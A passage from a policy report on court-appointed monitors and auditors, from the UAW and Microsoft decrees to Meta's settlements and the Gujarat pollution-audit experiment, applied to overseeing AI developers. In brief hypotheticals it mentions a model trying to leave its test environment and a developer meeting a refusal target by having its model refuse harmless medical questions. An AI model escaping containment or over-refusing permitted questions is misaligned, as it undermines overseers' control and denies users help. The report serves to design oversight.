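The second dispute lasted much longer. In February 2024 Barofsky began investigating claims that Shawn Fain, the union's president, had retaliated against Secretary-Treasurer Margaret Mock by having the executive board take departments away from her. He later added similar claims from Rich Boyer, a vice president. He also investigated Fain's allegations that Mock had mishandled expense claims. ArcaMax's *Judge orders UAW officials to produce records* reports that his requests eventually covered more than 21 officials,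 employees and outside lawyers, and 50 search terms.

ABC News' *Federal watchdog investigates UAW president Shawn Fain, accuses union of being uncooperative* reported that by June the union had made people available for interviews but had delivered only a fraction of the documents. Its lawyers wanted to read everything first and redact privileged advice and bargaining strategy. The union also argued that Barofsky could demand documents only after bringing charges. ArcaMax's *UAW's court filing highlights tension with federal monitor* quotes a filing in which the union said his request "amounts to a takeover of the UAW's computer and email systems".

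In July, both sides asked Judge David Lawson to interpret the decree, and he heard them in November. Bloomberg Law's *UAW Seeks to Shield Union President's Texts From Federal Probe* (2024) reports that the union's lawyers objected particularly to handing over Fain's text messages. By then, ArcaMax reports, the union had delivered almost 185,000 documents and redacted fewer than 600.

Lawson ruled on 16 December, about ten months after the first requests. He ordered the union to hand over full copies without further delay. It could temporarily hold back only minutes and recordings of meetings about bargaining strategy or privileged advice, and it had to provide a log of anything in them that it refused to produce. In return, Barofsky had to warn the union before sharing any document that might be privileged. If the union objected, he could not share it, even with the government, unless the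 judge allowed it.

Lawson relied heavily on the wording of this decree. It gave Barofsky the president's and board's authority to bring charges, and the union's constitution let the president and board obtain all its records. Lawson concluded that the union could not keep from Barofsky what its own leaders were free to read. Lawson was not convinced by Barofsky's other argument, that he was like a receiver, someone a court puts in charge of an organisation, and could therefore waive the union's privilege. A company's monitor without the powers this decree gave Barofsky would find Lawson's reasoning much harder to use.

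The union then produced the redacted documents in full, as Barofsky (2025) confirmed a month later in *Monitor's Eleventh Status Report*. *Cost of fed oversight of UAW skyrockets as union moves from scandal*, by Snell, Noble and Ramseth, reports that the documents bore on his conclusion that the union's compliance director and Fain's chief of staff had worked together to make false accusations against Mock. Barofsky also found that someone had deleted text messages from the phones of Fain and the compliance director. At least 123 were missing from Fain's phone, and the monitor's team recovered messages from other officials' phones. Fain suggested that he might have deleted them by accident. Barofsky brought no charges, and the union restored Mock and Boyer to their posts.

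### The charge of overreach

The union has a stronger complaint about what Barofsky did outside his investigations. In late 2023 its board called for a ceasefire in Gaza. Labor Notes' *On Eve of Election, UAW's Shawn Fain Stands Up to Government Monitor* (2026) reports that Barofsky phoned Fain to argue against that position, and later sent the board material questioning a local branch's right to support a boycott of Israel. He accepted that foreign affairs were outside his jurisdiction and called the advice personal. Levin and Paul argued in *Why Is the UAW's Federal Monitor Involving Himself in the Union's Stance* that his interference cast doubt on his ability to continue as monitor. His law firm said he had acted with professionalism and integrity.

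A monitor's advice on foreign policy can hardly be merely personal when he can bring charges against the person he is advising. The conversations also gave the union a reason to question his motives for everything that followed. In June 2026 Barofsky published a report accusing Fain of retaliating against Boyer, who was by then running against Fain for president. *The War on the UAW* (Fanger, 2026) recounts that Fain accused Barofsky of election interference and said he had "a political grudge". Fain won re-election that autumn by a huge margin. *The Militants' Victory at the UAW* (Meyerson, 2026) called the monitor "out-of-control".

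The dispute over documents may have contributed to that awkward timing. Barofsky's lawyer told the judge in 2024 that the investigations would probably have been finished if the union had cooperated. But Lawson's order came 18 months before the report, so the union's delay cannot fully explain the timing.

Judges have also taken complaints about overreach seriously in other settings. The Second Circuit confined Bromwich to the compliance program and confirmed that he had to respect the role of Apple's lawyers. Lawson sided with Barofsky on documents but stressed that the monitor could not run the union or insert himself into its negotiations with employers. A company that objects to a monitor's request may therefore be enforcing the limits both sides agreed to, rather than obstructing the order.

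### How delay works as a refusal

A monitor's term usually has a fixed end, so a company can keep something from the monitor by arguing about it for long enough. Bromwich's dispute over scope took almost four months of a two-year term. Barofsky's took ten months, but his term was six years. The same dispute would have used up about two-fifths of a two-year term.

The company need not be acting in bad faith. Lawson accepted that the union had raised a genuine question about the decree's meaning. Much of the delay came from lawyers checking an enormous number of documents for a few sensitive ones, and the union eventually redacted fewer than one in 300. Delay can also be expensive for the organisation that causes it. According to Snell and colleagues, Barofsky's firm charged the union more than $7 million in 2025, almost 21% more than the year before, while pursuing the investigations.

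An AI developer could raise the same objections. Training logs would rarely be privileged, because attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers rather than the underlying facts, and engineers keep the logs for their own work. A company cannot make a log privileged by sending a copy to its lawyers. But an analysis that lawyers commission after a dangerous incident could well be privileged. A developer that routed every safety investigation through its legal department could leave a monitor with plenty of raw records but little explanation of them.

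None of the three disputes was really about trade secrets, which an AI developer would probably raise first. The closest parallel is the UAW's bargaining strategy, which would have been valuable to the carmakers it was negotiating with. Lawson let Barofsky read most of the documents about strategy and protected the union mainly by restricting what he could pass on. The same solution could work for a developer's training methods, although source code and raw data need extra precautions.

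Employee privacy is a stronger objection, because the employees whose messages a monitor reads did not sign the settlement. But an access clause should cover work messages on personal phones and forbid deleting them. In the UAW case, the monitor, Neil Barofsky, recovered some of the missing texts only because other people had kept their copies.

### Clauses that shorten disputes

Some disputes ended quickly once someone used the procedure in the order. When Apple finally asked Cote whether its staff could bring lawyers to interviews, she confirmed that they could. The argument about Bromwich's hourly rate went to a magistrate judge, who mediated a compromise. Both times the parties already had a judge who knew the case, whereas Thompson had to negotiate with Volkswagen under terms that normally left the two sides to settle such disagreements cooperatively.

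Having a judge available is not enough, though. Lawson ruled 20 days after the hearing, but more than five months had passed since the two sides filed their motions, and the union could continue its review during that time. The ten-day deadline in Apple's case had a similar weakness. It limited the time for raising an objection with the government but did not force Apple to take the dispute to Cote, so Apple could refuse an interview and wait. A stricter clause would require the company to hand over the material unless it asked the judge for protection within a set number of days.

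Lawson reversed the usual sequence of a privilege dispute by ordering the union to produce most documents immediately and letting it object later, before Barofsky shared them. This was fair because Lawson had already ordered in August 2021, at the union's request, that giving privileged documents to the monitor would not waive the privilege in this or any other case. A similar American order would have addressed part of Volkswagen's worry about lawsuits, but it could not have bound German prosecutors or courts.

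Unless the company has to log the documents it withholds, the monitor may not know they exist. With a log, the monitor can challenge whether a particular memo is privileged, and the company has to justify each entry. The log works best when the company can withhold very little, as in Lawson's order, because compiling a log for thousands of documents can take months.

Clear wording at the start would have prevented the worst of the Apple dispute. Cote's injunction should have said whether interviews could begin before the 90 days were up. It could also have said whether Bromwich was to check only the company's policies or also its employees' conduct, which the appeals court had to settle in February 2014. For time lost despite clear wording, the UAW decree has a useful safeguard that lets either side ask the judge to extend the six-year term for good reason.

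## Orders that give outsiders software, algorithms and raw data

In a few cases, outsiders have examined a company's technology. Three software experts had access to Microsoft's source code for more than eight years. A consulting firm checked whether Meta's algorithm for distributing housing ads met numerical targets, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to open its raw data to an auditor who will check how the company protects teenagers. Apple's monitor, by contrast, could read the company's antitrust policies but could not investigate whether its staff obeyed antitrust law.

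The people who drafted these orders had to solve problems that would also arise at an AI developer, such as how to let experts read valuable code without leaking it, and how to tell whether a complicated system does what the company promised. None of the orders is about dangerous AI models.

### Microsoft's source code

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly against competitors such as the browser maker Netscape. The federal case ended in a consent decree in November 2002. The decree required Microsoft to give other companies technical information that would help their products work with Windows. Lawyers could hardly judge whether that information was complete, so the decree also created a Technical Committee of three experts in software design and programming.

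The government and the states that had settled chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year could normally serve, and members could not work for any of those companies for two years after leaving the committee. The committee could hire its own staff at Microsoft's expense.

The broad access clause let the committee interview employees, copy documents, enter buildings and use the systems that Microsoft's own staff used. The committee could also read the source code and experiment with it. Everyone who saw the code had to sign Microsoft's standard confidentiality agreement, whose terms the government had to approve. If a competitor complained that Microsoft was withholding something, the committee could investigate and discuss a solution with the competitor, but could not reveal Microsoft's secrets.

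Microsoft also won a more unusual protection. The committee had to alert the government and the states if it suspected a violation, but they could not use its findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. To enforce the decree, government lawyers would have had to prove the violation with evidence they gathered themselves. This was possible, because they had the right to inspect Microsoft's code and records, but slow. But the protection probably made it easier to fix problems informally, because Microsoft's engineers could discuss them with the committee without worrying that its members would later testify against the company.

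The committee's most important work concerned protocols, the rules by which a Windows PC exchanges messages with a server. Microsoft had to license these to companies that made competing server software, and supply documentation for them. The committee's engineers tested the documentation by trying to write working software from it. Wherever they got stuck, the documentation had a gap or a mistake, and they reported thousands of these over the years. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the documentation, which eventually took hundreds of people.

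The decree was due to end in November 2007. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended it by two years, largely because Microsoft still had not produced complete and usable documentation. The parties later agreed to extend it again, to May 2011.

For someone checking an AI developer, the committee's test may be more useful than its access to the code. Trying to build something from the documentation showed whether a competitor could use it, which reading millions of lines of Windows code would not have done. An auditor could likewise repeat a safety test from the developer's written description, using the same model, and see whether the results matched. Speed is a concern, because Microsoft took most of a decade to fix its documentation, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

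### A numerical target for Meta's housing ads

Microsoft's committee had to judge whether documentation was good enough. In a 2022 settlement over housing advertisements, the Justice Department and Meta instead agreed to measure compliance numerically.

The department sued Meta that June under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. Facebook advertisers choose an audience for an ad, and Meta's algorithm then chooses who in that audience sees it. According to the complaint, the algorithm relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, so a landlord's ad could reach mostly white users even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and promised to build a system to correct such imbalances. If the department had found the new system inadequate, it could have gone back to court.

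The two sides agreed on the details in January 2023. Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who are eligible to see a housing ad with the people who are shown it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 42% of the impressions (the times the ad appears on a screen), the variance for sex is 8%, because 8% of the impressions would have to go to women instead of men for the two groups to match. The system measures the variance repeatedly while the ad is running and adjusts the ad's bids in Meta's advertising auctions, which changes who sees it.

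By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for sex in 91.7% of the housing ads the targets covered, and for race and ethnicity in 81.0% of them. Meta does not ask American users for their race, so the system uses statistical estimates based on surnames and places of residence, with random noise added to protect privacy.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the independent reviewer and verified the results Meta reported every four months. Meta had to give Guidehouse any information needed to verify them, and a judge would settle disputes about what the company had to disclose. Guidehouse found that Meta was meeting its targets. The court's oversight was due to end in June 2026.

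Meta could meet the targets without more people seeing housing ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by buying ads as ordinary customers. They found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The targets were measured in impressions rather than individuals, and Meta could meet them by showing an ad less often to the group that had been seeing more of it.

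A reviewer who checks only whether a company has met a numerical target will miss problems caused by how the company met it. Suppose an order required an AI model to refuse 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The developer could comply by making the model refuse nearly every question about viruses, including those from doctors. The order would need a second target for answering harmless questions, and the reviewer would need enough freedom to look for side effects that neither target covered.

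### RealPage's training data and Google's search code

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department accused the company of using confidential data from competing landlords to help landlords keep rents high. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent. The company could still train its models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old, but the models could not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor would check that RealPage complies.

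These terms regulate how a company trains a model as well as how its customers use it. A monitor could hardly verify the 12-month limit from the recommended rents, since old and new leases might produce similar figures. The monitor would have to trace the training data back to the original leases and check their dates. An AI developer's promise to keep certain material out of its training data, such as instructions for making a virus more dangerous, would require a similar check. RealPage's monitor at least has a clear standard, because the limit is a fixed number of months.

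After a trial, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The remedies he ordered in 2025 require Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and they create a technical committee that helps work out how to do this without exposing users' private information. Committee members need expertise in some combination of fields that include software engineering, AI and data security. They can examine Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement, much as Microsoft's committee did.

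A judge can therefore give outsiders access to a company's most valuable code even if the company has not agreed to a settlement. The conflict-of-interest rules for Google's committee are looser than those in the Microsoft case. Members must not have worked for Google or its competitors in the six months before they join, and they must not work for them for a year after they leave. Shorter periods make it easier to find qualified people, which would help greatly in AI, where many of the leading experts have worked for one of a few companies, but they also make it easier for a member to expect a later job at the company.

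### New Mexico's request for a monitor

New Mexico, which had sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, asked a judge for a monitor at the company but did not get one. In March 2026, a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set the penalties at $375 million (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

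In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. KANW (2026) reports that the state wanted an order to "fundamentally restructure how Meta operates for children" and a court-appointed monitor to oversee the changes.

Meta's first witness, a senior data scientist at Instagram, testified that a monitor could do more harm than good (Swift, 2026, *Meta begins defense in New Mexico social media remedies trial*). Two days later, a compliance executive told the judge that a monitor would only slow the development of new child safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*).

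The strength of this objection depends on the monitor's powers. A monitor who had to approve every new feature could slow Meta down, as the FTC's 2023 proposal for its assessor might have done. If the monitor instead examined features already in use, as Guidehouse did with the housing ads, the reviews would take some engineers' time but would not delay a launch.

Biedscheid seemed wary of taking on too much himself. News From The States reports that, as the trial ended, he told the lawyers he was not "a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one". He ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, but he rejected the monitor. New Mexico Courts' *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026) gives his reasons.

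Biedscheid compared Meta to a factory that pollutes the air. A monitor would usually measure the pollution and report whether it was within acceptable limits. The state's monitor would also have chosen which pollutants to test and what levels were acceptable, and might have decided whether the factory should make a different product. He called the proposed standards "extremely vague". He also thought his judgment covered so many subjects that a monitor was unlikely to be helpful with all of them.

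Meta must instead file reports on itself with the court every June and December for five years. If it breaks a term of the judgment, the state can ask the judge for penalties or further measures. The state may have any agency or outside expert review Meta's compliance, but the judgment gives those reviewers no special right to inspect the company's systems.

This arrangement works well for requirements that anyone can see. An investigator with a test account can check whether Instagram hides like counts from teenagers. But Meta must also improve its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years. Meta reports both the starting rate and the later ones, and the judge assigned no outsider to check the calculations.

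Biedscheid also refused to order any changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms. He considered the state's requests too vague to measure and an unreasonable interference with the business. They would also probably have violated the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. But Meta must maintain the library of content that it opens to independent researchers, and university research boards, instead of Meta, will decide who is qualified and which projects have merit.

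The judge's first reason for rejecting the monitor is good. Guidehouse could do its job because Meta and the Justice Department had already agreed on what to measure, and a monitor who both sets the standard and checks compliance has a great deal of power. The judge's second reason is weaker, since a monitor can hire specialists, as Microsoft's committee did. His own judgment also included objective requirements that a monitor could have checked.

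He reserved the option of appointing a monitor or special master (an expert who assists a judge) if one requirement keeps causing disputes. But the state has to discover a violation before it can dispute it, and it will depend largely on Meta's own reports for anything that happens inside the company's systems.

### What Meta's auditor may examine

Twenty days after that judgment, Meta settled with most of the other states and agreed to let an outsider check its work. The states had sued in 2023, alleging that the company had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled families about the risks. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled on 26 August while denying the allegations.

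Meta will pay up to about $17 billion. Roughly $5 billion of that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day the parties asked her to (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. Facebook and Instagram will limit them to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction. Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified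 accuracy.

Meta and a bipartisan committee with members from at most six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor to check these changes. The states can therefore reject someone too close to Meta, but Meta can also reject someone it expects to be too tough.

The access clause covers staff and systems as well as "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications". The raw data may prove the most important. If Meta said it had answered 94% of teenagers' reports within six hours, an auditor with only aggregated data could check little more than the arithmetic. With the raw data, the auditor could recalculate the percentage from the times when each report arrived and Meta responded, and look for reports the company had left out. If Meta had excluded thousands of reports as duplicates, the auditor could read some of them and ask the engineers who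 wrote the filter why it had excluded them.

The auditor can do much more than Apple's monitor could, because it can compare Meta's policies with what happened to users. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the auditor gets only material that is nonprivileged and necessary for evaluating how Meta has carried out the settlement. A company that wanted to delay could argue about what is necessary, but the states could take that argument to a judge because the judgment is a court order.

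An AI developer's auditor would need a few more things on the list, such as access to the models themselves, but the principle is the same. If a developer reported that its model had tried to leave its test environment in only two of 10,000 trials, the auditor would want the records of all 10,000, including any the developer had discarded as faulty.

### What happens when the auditor finds a problem

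The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee of attorneys general, whereas auditors hired under the September 2026 accord will report to their client's board.

If the auditor identifies a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding", Bansal and Hendrix report, so Meta has a strong reason to argue that a weakness is not material. If the age-checking system missed one teenager in 50, for example, the auditor might call that a serious failure, while Meta might call it a normal error rate. The accuracy thresholds in the settlement should resolve that dispute, but the auditor will have to use judgment about less measurable terms, such as Meta's promise to improve its existing safety measures.

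Neither the auditor nor the committee can punish Meta. Swift (2026) says they decide whether the company is honouring the settlement, but if Meta disagreed, the states would have to go to court. The courts that enter the judgments keep the power to enforce or change them, according to JURIST. Private individuals cannot sue over a violation of the agreement, but they can still bring their own claims against Meta.

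The public will learn less than the attorneys general. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, welcomed independent verification but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. People outside government would be unlikely to see the data. Summaries of the findings will be public, but they would not let another expert check, as Gray did with PwC's privacy reviews, whether the auditor had tested the right things.

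The settlement also forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features, but the audit does not cover that ban. This omission seems strange, because an auditor with access to Meta's raw data is well placed to notice that a public claim about teenagers' safety is untrue, whereas a state would first have to suspect deception and then investigate it. The gap would matter even more in a settlement with an AI developer accused of misleading customers about its safety, because an audit that covered only the developer's controls, and not its public statements about them, would not check whether the alleged deception had continued.

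The audit is also shorter than the settlement. Gioino reports that the auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, while JURIST reports that most of the obligations last ten. This makes some sense, since most of the changes are due early and an audit is expensive. But Meta will keep redesigning its products, and a system that passed in the fifth year could be quite different by the eighth. The states could still investigate after the auditor left, but they would no longer have someone inside the company who already knew how the systems worked.

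It is too early to say how well the auditor will do. Meta has six months from the judgment to make its product changes, so many of the features the auditor must examine are not required until late February 2027.

### Why the settlement went further than the trial

New Mexico won at trial but got less outside oversight than the states that settled. It did get some terms those states did not, as the table shows.

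| | New Mexico's judgment | The other states' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | Meta reports on itself twice a year, and the state can review the reports | An auditor approved by Meta and the attorneys general |
| Access to Meta's data | No special access for the state | Staff, systems, documents and raw data, except privileged material |
| Who can read the reports | Anyone, because Meta files them with the court | The committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public |
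| Length | Five years | Five years of audits, ten years for most other terms |
| Meta's AI chatbots | Meta must prevent romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18 | No direct ban on such conversations |

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino that he had hoped the national settlement would include the chatbot ban, but he called the settlement "real progress". Swift, by contrast, describes the national settlement's auditor as an example of the "compliance teeth" that New Mexico failed to get. Neither agreement includes both the chatbot ban and the auditor.

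The law partly explains the difference. Biedscheid could impose only what the evidence and the law supported, while the states that settled could go further under Firefighters v. Cleveland. He also worried repeatedly about restricting Meta while its competitors remained free. Meta had much more to lose against dozens of states, especially with damaging evidence coming out in court. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety, said that Zuckerberg "saw the hammer coming down".

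The settlement also weakens Meta's objection in New Mexico. In May a Meta executive said that a monitor would slow down safety work, but in August Meta accepted an auditor with access to its staff and raw data. Meta might fairly answer that this auditor is different because Meta helps choose the person and can decline most of the recommendations. But that argument concerns the monitor's powers rather than whether an outsider should see the data.

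Judging from both cases, states suing AI developers should specify exactly what a monitor will measure and what result counts as compliance if they want a judge to impose one, but they can ask for more in a negotiated settlement. California and all eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had joined the Meta settlement two months earlier, so their lawyers already have an access clause that a large technology company has signed. Florida, which sued OpenAI first and asked for independent safety approvals, is not on California's list of states that joined.

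## Who chooses and pays the monitor, and the evidence on capture

A company under a monitorship normally pays the monitor and often proposes the candidates. Both arrangements give the monitor reasons to be lenient, though neither lets the company dictate the report.

A company usually cannot dismiss its monitor for a critical report, so the monitor's current fee matters less than its hope of future work. Suppose a consulting firm is monitoring an AI developer and hopes to win $20 million of later work from other developers. If an honest but harsh report would cut its chance of winning that work by 25 percentage points, writing one would cost the firm $5 million on average. A softened report might cost it $40 million in fines and lost clients, but only if someone discovered it. Softening the report is therefore the more profitable choice if the chance of discovery is 5%, which makes the expected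 cost $2 million, but not if the chance is 20%, which makes it $8 million.

Monitors also depend on the company for information. A monitor who doesn't know how a developer stores its training logs has to ask the engineers, and may hesitate to annoy people whose help they will need for two more years. Max Bazerman and two colleagues went further in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

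Some incentives work against the company. Monitors who bill by the hour earn more by extending their work, and Apple suspected its monitor, Bromwich, of doing this. Monitors who want more appointments also need to please the prosecutors who recommend them.

### Softened reports in New York

Between 2013 and 2015, New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, penalised three consulting firms over reports on banks that had dealt with countries under US sanctions.

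Standard Chartered, a British bank, hired Deloitte under a 2004 agreement with regulators after failures in its controls against money laundering. Deloitte's draft report included a recommendation that discussed how banks could manipulate wire messages to evade such controls. The bank asked Deloitte to delete it, and Deloitte agreed. Fox Business' *Deloitte to pay $10 million to settle misconduct accusations* quotes an email in which a Deloitte partner said he had "drafted the watered-down version" because the material was "too politically sensitive" for both the bank and his own firm.

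In June 2013 Deloitte's financial advisory arm agreed to pay $10 million and to take no new consulting work at New York-regulated banks for a year. It had shared other banks' confidential information with Standard Chartered. Investigators found no evidence that it had helped the bank launder money, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators say Deloitte unit agrees to 1-year ban*.

The PwC case is worse, because PwC told the regulator the opposite of what it had first written. PwC, which later reviewed Facebook's privacy program, was examining payments at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ and learned that the bank had given staff a written instruction on handling foreign transfers involving sanctioned countries. Posner (2014) recounts that PwC wrote in its draft that, had it known about the instruction, it would have "used a different approach" and recommended a forensic review of the wire transfers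 from the start. The bank asked PwC to remove this passage, and PwC replaced it with a statement, largely dictated by the bank's lawyers, that the instruction would not have affected the completeness of the data.

PwC paid $25 million in August 2014, and its regulatory advisory unit accepted a two-year suspension from new work of this kind. DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014) reports that the bank paid $315 million that November for pressuring PwC, in addition to the $250 million it had already paid over the transactions.

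The evidence against Promontory is more open to argument. Standard Chartered had hired the firm to review its past transactions, and the New York State Department of Financial Services concluded in 2015 that Promontory's reports showed a lack of independent judgment. Export Law Blog called the department "over-reaching" and described the offence as changing some words at the request of the bank's lawyers. Two weeks after the department published its findings, Promontory settled for $15 million and agreed to take no new work requiring access to the department's confidential information for six months. In the department's *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, the firm conceded only that some of its actions "did not meet the Department's current requirements". It also promised to document any changes that a client or its lawyers suggested making to a report for the department.

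In these cases, respected firms changed supposedly independent reports to suit a client. The cases cannot show how often this happens, because the regulator investigated only a few engagements. All three firms were consultants hired by the bank, which could discuss drafts with them before the regulator saw the final version.

Standard Chartered later had a monitor under a 2012 order. The Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists reports that this monitor found failures in the bank's transaction monitoring that the bank had not disclosed. In 2014 the bank paid another $300 million and had to keep the monitor for two more years. The bank paid for this monitor too, so payment by the company does not always produce a favourable report. But the monitor worked for a regulator that had just punished the bank and was watching it closely.

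### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on whether different rules make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The system already had some sensible safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and letting the regulator revoke its certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the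 most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings.

Of the 473 plants in the study, 240 stayed under the existing system. The researchers randomly selected the other 233 for a new one with these rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
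- Engineering colleges measured 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the re-checks, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

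Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but the colleges found 19% there. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but it did not eliminate cheating, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Choosing more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked at plants under both systems, and these firms reported more violations where the new rules applied. This is encouraging evidence against the strongest version of Bazerman's argument, because auditors who apparently could not be impartial under one set of rules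 did much better under another.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator usually reserved its toughest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for pollution far above the limit, so plants slightly over it had much less to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

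The researchers also cannot say how much each rule contributed, because they introduced the first three together. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when the bonus began, although they did not randomise its timing. An agency that copied only the central fund could not assume it would get the 80% reduction.

### One developer and a handful of auditors

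Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants. A court order against an AI developer would cover one company, and perhaps only a few organisations could examine its most advanced models. An agency could pick a monitor from them at random, but that would achieve little if most had already worked for the developer or hoped to.

Paying auditors from a separate fund would be much easier to copy. The developer could deposit the money with an agency or court, which would pay the auditor a fee set in advance. The developer could then no longer delay payment to show its displeasure. It could still tempt the auditor to be lenient by offering a lucrative contract after the order ended.

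Re-checks could also work if the order named a second team. That team could choose 20 of an auditor's 100 safety tests at random, repeat them on the same model and compare the results. But unlike a pollution reading, much of an AI audit would involve judgment. Two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's containment was adequate. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could make the auditor timid, so it would be safer to pay it only for tests with clear results.

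Frequent rotation would be expensive because each new auditor would have to learn the developer's training system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for the same reason when auditors must spend time learning a client's books. They also argue that a market with only a few large auditors could encourage honesty, since each has a valuable reputation to protect. But they doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator, and the New York cases support that doubt because Deloitte and PwC both had well-known names to protect.

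The biggest difference between the plants and a leading AI developer may be how much power they have. The plants were small or medium-sized businesses with less than about $2 million in capital. A leading AI developer can challenge a re-check in court or hire away the people who designed it. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at such a company.

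### John Ashcroft's appointment at Zimmer

If the government chooses the monitor instead, officials can give the job to people they know. In September 2007, Zimmer, which makes artificial hips and knees, signed a deferred prosecution agreement over payments to surgeons who used its products. Several competitors settled at the same time. Christopher Christie, the US attorney for New Jersey, selected the monitors, and for Zimmer he chose a consulting firm run by John Ashcroft, who had been attorney general, and therefore Christie's boss, until 2005.

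Zimmer estimated that it would pay Ashcroft's firm between $28 million and $52 million over 18 months. The appointment, made without public bidding, caused an outcry in Congress. Ashcroft told a House subcommittee in March 2008 that the arrangement cost taxpayers nothing. That was true, but it didn't answer the complaint that a prosecutor could direct millions of dollars of a company's money to a former superior. A company facing criminal charges also can't easily object.

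Just before the hearing, the department issued Morford's rules, which made it harder for one prosecutor to arrange such an appointment.

The danger in Zimmer's case was that monitorships would become rewards for prosecutors' friends, who might then feel more loyal to the prosecutors than to the terms of the agreement. The case is not evidence that the company captured its monitor or that Ashcroft's team did poor work.

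### The Government Accountability Office's findings

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined these appointments in 2009 and recommended that June that prosecutors record how and why they selected each monitor. Without such records, nobody could easily check whether a choice was based on merit.

GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) found that prosecutors had followed the new rules in the appointments made since March 2008. Of 42 people who had served as monitors under deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, 23 had previously worked for the Justice Department. They had left an average of 13 years before their appointment, which makes it less convincing that prosecutors were simply rewarding recent colleagues. But eight had once worked in the same office or division that oversaw the agreement.

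Former prosecutors have useful experience, and some companies may prefer a monitor the department trusts. But a pool drawn so heavily from one profession could lack other skills.

GAO also spoke to 13 companies, and more than half raised concerns about their monitor's cost, scope or amount of work. Some did not know they could take a dispute to the department, or were reluctant to. Compliance Week reports that GAO wanted every agreement to explain what role prosecutors could play in resolving such disputes.

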